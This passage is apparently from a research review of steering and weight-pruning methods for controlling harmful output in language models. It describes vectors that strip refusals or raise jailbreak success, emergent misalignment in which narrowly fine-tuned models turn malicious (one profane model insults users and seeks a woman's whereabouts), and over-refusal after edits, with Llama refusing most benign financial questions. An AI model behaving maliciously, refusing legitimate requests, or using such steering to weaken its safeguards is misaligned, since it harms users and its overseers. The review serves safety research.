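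Steering also had a harmful effect that refusal rates did not measure. Before steering, 8.6% of the alternatives that Llama offered in reply to harmful requests were unsafe. With steering, 18% were unsafe, and Llama offered alternatives about three times as often. Unsafe alternatives therefore rose from about 2% to 13% of all replies to harmful requests, even though the refusal rate hardly changed.

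### Steering one topic without a gate

A direction for one topic can sometimes be selective without a gate. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) tried to stop Qwen models from refusing questions about Chinese politics while keeping their refusals of harmful requests. They used a language model to judge refusals because the Qwen models often gave government-aligned statements instead of refusing explicitly.

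Their most successful method starts with the difference between the average activations for refused political prompts (*P*) and for a varied set of answered prompts (*N*), then adjusts it:

*v* ∝ (Σ_N + λ*I*)⁻¹ (μ_P − μ_N)

Here μ_P and μ_N are weighted averages, Σ_N is the covariance of the answered prompts, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The adjustment gives less weight to directions along which ordinary answered prompts vary a lot, so the vector is less likely to disturb those prompts.

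| Model | Political prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters | 92% → 24% | 99% → 99% |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 81% → 35% | 98% → 78% |
| 4 billion, standard | 89% → 33% | 99% → 55% |

The large model's result is the best evidence in this section for a separate direction, because refusals of harmful requests did not fall even though the vector acted on every prompt. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that larger models distinguish between types of refusal that smaller ones merge. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests on only three models, which also differed in architecture, and the experiments used different steering strengths and numbers of layers.

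The result also depended on the method. Seven other combinations of training data and method lowered the large model's refusal rate for harmful prompts to between 81% and 92%. The successful combination reduced accuracy on a set of engineering questions from 77% to 68%. It may also have removed some defensible refusals, since García-Ferrero and colleagues considered a refusal rate of 30% to 40% a reasonable target for the political prompts, some of which could incite insurrection.

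García-Ferrero and colleagues also reversed the vector to make the large model refuse political questions from around the world. Refusals rose from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on general prompts, and to 72% with a modest increase in over-refusal. Pushing refusals towards 100% made the model refuse most general prompts too. They suggest adding a gate to make the system more robust, so even this relatively selective direction seems to need one when the model must refuse every targeted question.

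### Whether the gain comes from the direction or the decision

Deciding when to steer probably accounts for more of the gain than using separate directions. ALTSTEER kept over-refusal low with a single vector for all harms, while other selective methods did much worse when their decisions about when to steer were poor. In *DAPI*, too, much of the fluency advantage came from leaving harmless text unsteered. The evidence for separate directions comes mainly from the results on the large Qwen model and from category steering's lead over the blended version, but neither result isolates the effect of separation.

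A cleaner experiment would compare steering with one general direction against steering with several category directions, each with and without the same gate, and report refusal and over-refusal for every category. If the general direction did as well as the category directions when both had the gate, a developer could work on better detection instead of building separate directions.

If an operator wants to block threats but allow swearing, the gate itself would still need to distinguish the two. Separate category directions may therefore be more useful for detection than for steering. A threat detector for the fiction service would need profane dialogue and violent scenes among its harmless examples.

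## Leakage: when acting on one category changes another

Intervening on one harm category often changes others, and whether that is welcome depends on the operator. Most operators would be pleased if suppressing help with malware also stopped the model from writing hate speech, which is an example of transfer. The spread is called leakage when the operator doesn't want it, as when the fiction service suppresses threats and the model also stops swearing or starts refusing harmless requests. The cosine between two categories' directions gives a first guess at how far an effect will spread from one to the other, but the measured effect often differs.

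### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

The broadest evidence of transfer comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. They changed the models' weights and left the activations alone. For each weight, they computed a score from a set of harmful requests and responses:

*I*(*W*_ij) = *W*_ij · ∂*L*/∂*W*_ij, with *L* = −log *p*(response | request)

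The loss *L* is low when the model is likely to write the harmful response. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly −*I*, so a weight with a negative score *I* makes the response more likely. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1. Removing it raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the response about 10% less likely.

Orgad and colleagues also scored the weights on ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign to keep any weight with a large influence on harmless answers. They then set to zero the weights with the most negative harm scores, except those that ranked highly for ordinary instructions. This removed about 0.0005% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 in a model with 8 billion.

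The tests covered Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 for willingness and specificity. With refusals disabled and the number of removed weights tuned for each model, harmfulness fell by 92% to 97%, while accuracy on trivia questions fell by at most ten percentage points. The effect was weaker on requests from a different dataset, where Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35 and the larger Qwen model still scored 0.46 after the removal.

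The effect depended on which weights were removed. Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model had almost no effect, and removing the next-ranked weights reduced harmfulness less than removing the top-ranked ones. When Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge with the same method, trivia accuracy and harmful output fell roughly together, so the method does not isolate every ability.

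### Transfer between kinds of harm

To measure transfer, Orgad and colleagues found the weights using one category and tested the model on another. The categories were adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. Some requests belong to two of these, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. When testing transfer from malware to privacy, they removed requests that involved both from each set. They checked the results by hand and skipped any pair with fewer than 50 requests left.

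Removing the weights for any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in all the others. For instance, removing the weights found with malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The filtering makes overlapping labels an unlikely explanation.

The sets of weights overlapped too. Orgad and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either:

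*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Two sets of 40,000 weights with 20,000 in common would have an index of 0.33. In all three models, the set for one harm consistently overlapped more with the set for another harm than with the set for answering trivia questions, where the overlap was close to zero.

This suits a developer who wants to suppress harmful answers in general better than it suits the fiction service. But the categories do not include threats or profanity, and the classifier measures how useful an answer is to someone with a harmful aim, which is a better measure for malware than for verbal abuse. A model could therefore lose the ability to write working malware and still produce profanity.

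The method also was not designed to keep the harms separate, since it protected only the weights for ordinary instructions. A developer who wanted to suppress threats but keep swearing could add profane dialogue to the protected examples. But if threats and profanity share most of their weights, protecting profanity might leave too few weights to remove for the method to have much effect on threats.

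### How safety training changes the weights

The weights behind harmful answers are easier to separate from the rest of the model after safety training. Orgad and colleagues could reduce harmfulness by 92% in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B while losing no more than five percentage points of trivia accuracy. Under the same limit, they could reduce it by only 48% in the version without chat training.

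For copies of Olmo 3 7B from successive training stages, the table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than ten points. Orgad and colleagues did not run the test with refusals disabled on the two earliest copies.

| Latest training stage | Refusals possible | Refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | |
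| Fine-tuning on example replies | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference training | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After fine-tuning on example replies, much of the reduction came from the model refusing more often, and the reduction shrank when refusals were disabled. After preference training, the ability to produce harmful answers was itself separable. Orgad and colleagues can't tell whether preference training caused this or the model needed more training of some kind. Qwen2.5 14B reached 97% even without chat training, perhaps because its pretraining data included refusals.

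Harm also separated better from trivia accuracy in larger models. The method did not work on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and worked best on those with 14 and 32 billion. Orgad and colleagues suggest that harmful abilities also overlap more in larger models, so a change aimed at one harm is more likely to affect the others. The size comparison did not measure how well harms separate from each other.

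### Effects on harmless requests

Some of the spread was unwanted. Orgad and colleagues wrote a set of harmless questions about financial advice, a subject in which models learn to refuse nearby requests, such as those about insider trading. They compared the answers before and after removing the weights:

| Model | Long answers | Apologies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% → 12.1% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 70.1% |
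| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.7% → 93.3% | 0% → 73.0% | 0% → 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.8% → 89.7% | 0% → 45.9% | 0% → 0.5% |

Llama became nearly useless for financial advice. The Qwen models usually apologised and then answered anyway, which is irritating but much less serious. Standard benchmarks showed little damage to any of the three models, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the problem. The comparable harmless material for threats would be villains' dialogue, news reports and requests from people who have received a threat.

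Refusals also spread to requests to analyse harm. After the removal, Qwen2.5 14B refused 99% of requests to explain why something was harmful, up from 1%. When asked whether a request was harmful, it refused 91% of the time, up from zero. This would be a problem for an operator who used the same model to moderate users' messages.

### Recognising harm without producing it

These refusals hid abilities the models still had. When Orgad and colleagues bypassed the refusals, Llama's harmfulness score was 0.04, down from 0.55, but the model still identified essentially every harmful request as harmful. Its explanations of why they were harmful scored 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identified 90% of harmful requests, down from 99%, and its explanation score fell from 5.0 to 3.9.

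Orgad and colleagues describe recognition as largely preserved, but this was true only for harmful requests. The share of harmless requests wrongly labeled harmful rose from 2% to 32% in Llama and from zero to 8% in Qwen. The edited Llama would raise far too many false alarms as a moderator.

The weights for producing harm, refusing, explaining and detecting hardly overlap, with a Jaccard index below 0.033 for every pair. But changing one set can still affect another ability. Removing the refusal weights with one method led Qwen to write fluent but wrong explanations of harm. For example, it objected to a request about pirating software by saying that "pirate software" was ambiguous and might mean software from pirate ships.

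### Shared weights and separate directions

Orgad and colleagues' results are compatible with the evidence that harm categories have different directions in a model's activations, because directions describe the signals passing through a model, while weights help process those signals.

Suppose one entry of an activation, *a*, is 1 for malware requests and another, *b*, is 1 for hate speech. A later layer adds them together and multiplies the sum by a weight *v* to set the strength of the harmful answer:

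strength = *v*(*a* + *b*)

The directions for malware and hate speech, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular, but setting the weight *v* to zero stops both kinds of answer. The weight is not sufficient for either harm, since there is no harmful output when *a* and *b* are both zero. It also contains no information about which harm the user asked for.

In this example, a developer could still build separate detectors for malware and hate speech by reading *a* and *b*, and could subtract the malware direction from the activation without affecting hate speech. Only an intervention at *v* or later would inevitably affect both. Real models are less tidy, and Orgad and colleagues found no short run of layers that accounted for the effect. In Llama, they had to remove the weights from half of the layers to match the full result, and in the Qwen models even half was not enough. A direction taken from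 one layer therefore shows only a small part of the process.

### Spread through training

Training can also spread misbehaviour from one subject to others. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as code with security holes, also behaves badly on unrelated questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from willingness to help with harmful requests. Their models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not show the same broad misbehaviour.

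Orgad and colleagues used three narrow subjects: bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples from one subject and had it answer 1,000 further questions. They used those answers to identify the weights that supported the bad advice, removed these weights from the original model and fine-tuned it again. They then asked it open-ended questions and counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, badly misaligned and outside the subject of the training data.

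Removing the weights reduced broad misbehaviour in every combination of model and subject. Removing weights found with one subject often reduced it in models trained on another, and the sets overlapped more with each other than with the weights for trivia. The edited models still learned to give bad advice on their training subject as thoroughly as unedited ones did, so the weights seem to matter for the spread of misbehaviour beyond that subject but not for the narrow behaviour itself.

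By contrast, removing the weights behind answers to harmful requests reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. This fits Betley and colleagues' distinction. It also means that "harm" has at least two groups of shared weights, and removing one does not reliably deal with the other.

*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* also finds that training on different narrow harmful tasks changes a model in similar ways. The weight updates have high cosine similarities and lie in shared subspaces. This may be because broad misbehaviour is easier to learn than narrow misbehaviour. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but the general solution is more stable and more efficient.

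The corresponding directions vary more. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, a direction from one misaligned model reduced misbehaviour in models trained on other datasets. But a very small adapter trained to cause the same misbehaviour learned a direction whose cosine similarity to the first was only 0.04. The two directions still had similar effects later in the model, as *a* and *b* do in the invented example.

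### Training on profanity

An operator might fine-tune a model to swear more convincingly, so it matters whether training on profanity affects other behavior in the same way. J. Hunter tested this in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (2025). One model wrote factual answers about Wikipedia topics, and another added swearing while keeping the facts. Two models screened the results for hostility to the reader, new speculation and other problems. Hunter fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the roughly 2,000 answers that passed, and trained a second copy on the original versions without swearing for comparison.

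The profane model misbehaved on unrelated questions, but an automated judge's scores overstated the problem. The judge gave low scores to answers that were crude but harmless, and some of this bias remained after Hunter instructed it to ignore the language. Hunter read the 75 lowest-rated answers and found 10 that were clearly malicious and 2 that were merely selfish. The comparison model produced no malicious answers.

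Most of the profane model's answers read like those of a person who swears a lot. It was verbally aggressive but usually still helpful, unlike the "cartoonishly evil" models produced by other kinds of training. But when a user said they were bored, the model insulted them, and when it was offered a wish, it asked for the name and whereabouts of a woman who had left it. Training on swearing had leaked into something close to harassment, even though the screening was meant to exclude hostility from the training data.

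This effect may not be limited to swearing. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* reports a similar result from training on harmless answers that mentioned excrement, and suggests that the model may have learned to disregard a norm of polite conversation. An operator who wants crude characters might therefore do better to ask for them in the prompt than to train the model on crude replies.

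Hunter, in *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, a later draft, compared steering vectors from six misaligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They formed three clusters:

| Pair of training subjects | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Medical advice and an independent repeat | 0.853 |
| Finance and sports | 0.746 |
| Profanity and malicious replies | 0.412 |
| Medical advice and malicious replies | −0.081 |
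| Medical advice and profanity | −0.235 |

Hunter concludes that these are independent mechanisms, although another passage of the draft describes a dominant component that all the vectors share. The measured cosines fit independence better. Comparing directions can also give a different impression from comparing weights. Hunter puts medical advice in a separate cluster from finance and sports, whereas Orgad and colleagues found that the three subjects share many weights.

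A reader of *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, a shorter post about the same work, commented that two training runs on the same data can differ considerably. Hunter, who had only one run for most subjects, replied that the two medical models, which came from different research groups, were nearly identical. That is reassuring for medical advice but is little evidence about profanity. Hunter also trained both the profane and the malicious model, so some of their similarity could come from a shared training procedure.

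The vectors also differed in how well they worked on other models. Hunter's vectors for profanity and malicious replies were 57% to 64% effective on the models trained to give bad advice, while the bad-advice vectors were only 12% to 15% effective on the profanity and malicious-reply models. Hunter takes this as a sign that changes to a model's persona spread more widely than changes to the content of its advice. The judge's bias against swearing could also explain part of the gap, since a vector that makes any model swear would lower that model's ratings.

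### Side effects of steering

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, made the most systematic measurement of leakage from steering. They chose 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, initiative and detection of harmful intent, and looked for a direction that reliably steered each one. They found directions for about 50 of them in each of three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They then steered at five strengths on a varied set of prompts and had a language model rate every reply for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. They measured the effect of steering one behaviour on another as the slope of the second behaviour's ratings against steering strength.

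Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points across the usable range of strengths. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007. In the smallest model, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine. Much of the leakage was a change in how long and elaborate the replies were, which accounted for about 64% of the variation. A developer who steers against one harm should therefore check whether the replies have simply become shorter.

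The side effects often depended on which of two behaviours was steered. When each behaviour affected the other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. For example, steering the smallest model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Symmetric measures such as cosine similarity can't predict such differences because they give the same value whichever behaviour is steered. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several alternatives explained 23%.

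In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found cosines much more informative. They steered six models towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, then measured how often simple attacks got harmful answers. Some vectors raised the attacks' success rate by up to 57 percentage points, and others lowered it by up to 50. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest.

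Ong and colleagues, however, found that a low cosine with the refusal direction did not predict that steering would leave refusals unchanged. The two groups' results may differ because they measured different things. Li and colleagues' strongest results concern one type of attack, and the published statistics imply only about nine vectors per model. Ong and colleagues rated refusal on a broad mix of prompts, most of which gave the model no reason to refuse. Li and colleagues also have causal evidence, since removing the part of each vector along the refusal direction consistently reduced its effect on the attacks. A large overlap with the refusal direction is therefore a good reason for concern, but steering may still affect refusals when the overlap is small.

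One of the traits Li and colleagues studied was hostility to LGBTQ people. Its direction pointed partly the same way as the refusal direction, and steering towards it made the models harder to attack. A developer who subtracted this direction to reduce hateful output would probably also weaken refusals of other harmful requests.

Side effects on safety are usually harmful. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, harmful changes made up 84.3% of the total unintended change. That total is the sum of the squared changes, so a few large failures could account for much of the harmful share.

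Neither Ong and colleagues nor Li and colleagues break their results down by harm category, so they can't tell the fiction service how much steering against threats would reduce swearing. But Ong and colleagues' method of forecasting could give a preliminary answer without any steering. It predicts the effect of behaviour *i* on behaviour *j* as

*M̂*_ij = (*W* *v*_i) · *r*_j

Here *v*_i is the steering direction for *i*, and *r*_j is a linear probe that detects *j* at a later layer. The matrix *W*, learned from ordinary text, estimates how a change at the steered layer will appear at the probe's layer. Because the forecast uses a direction for the steered behaviour and a probe for the affected one, the predicted effect of steering threats on profanity can differ from that of steering profanity on threats.

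Among the largest predicted effects, the method got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at predicting size, which depended mostly on how sensitive the affected behaviour was to steering in general. The method needs about 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary replies per model, whereas measuring all the side effects directly took about 128,000 steered replies.
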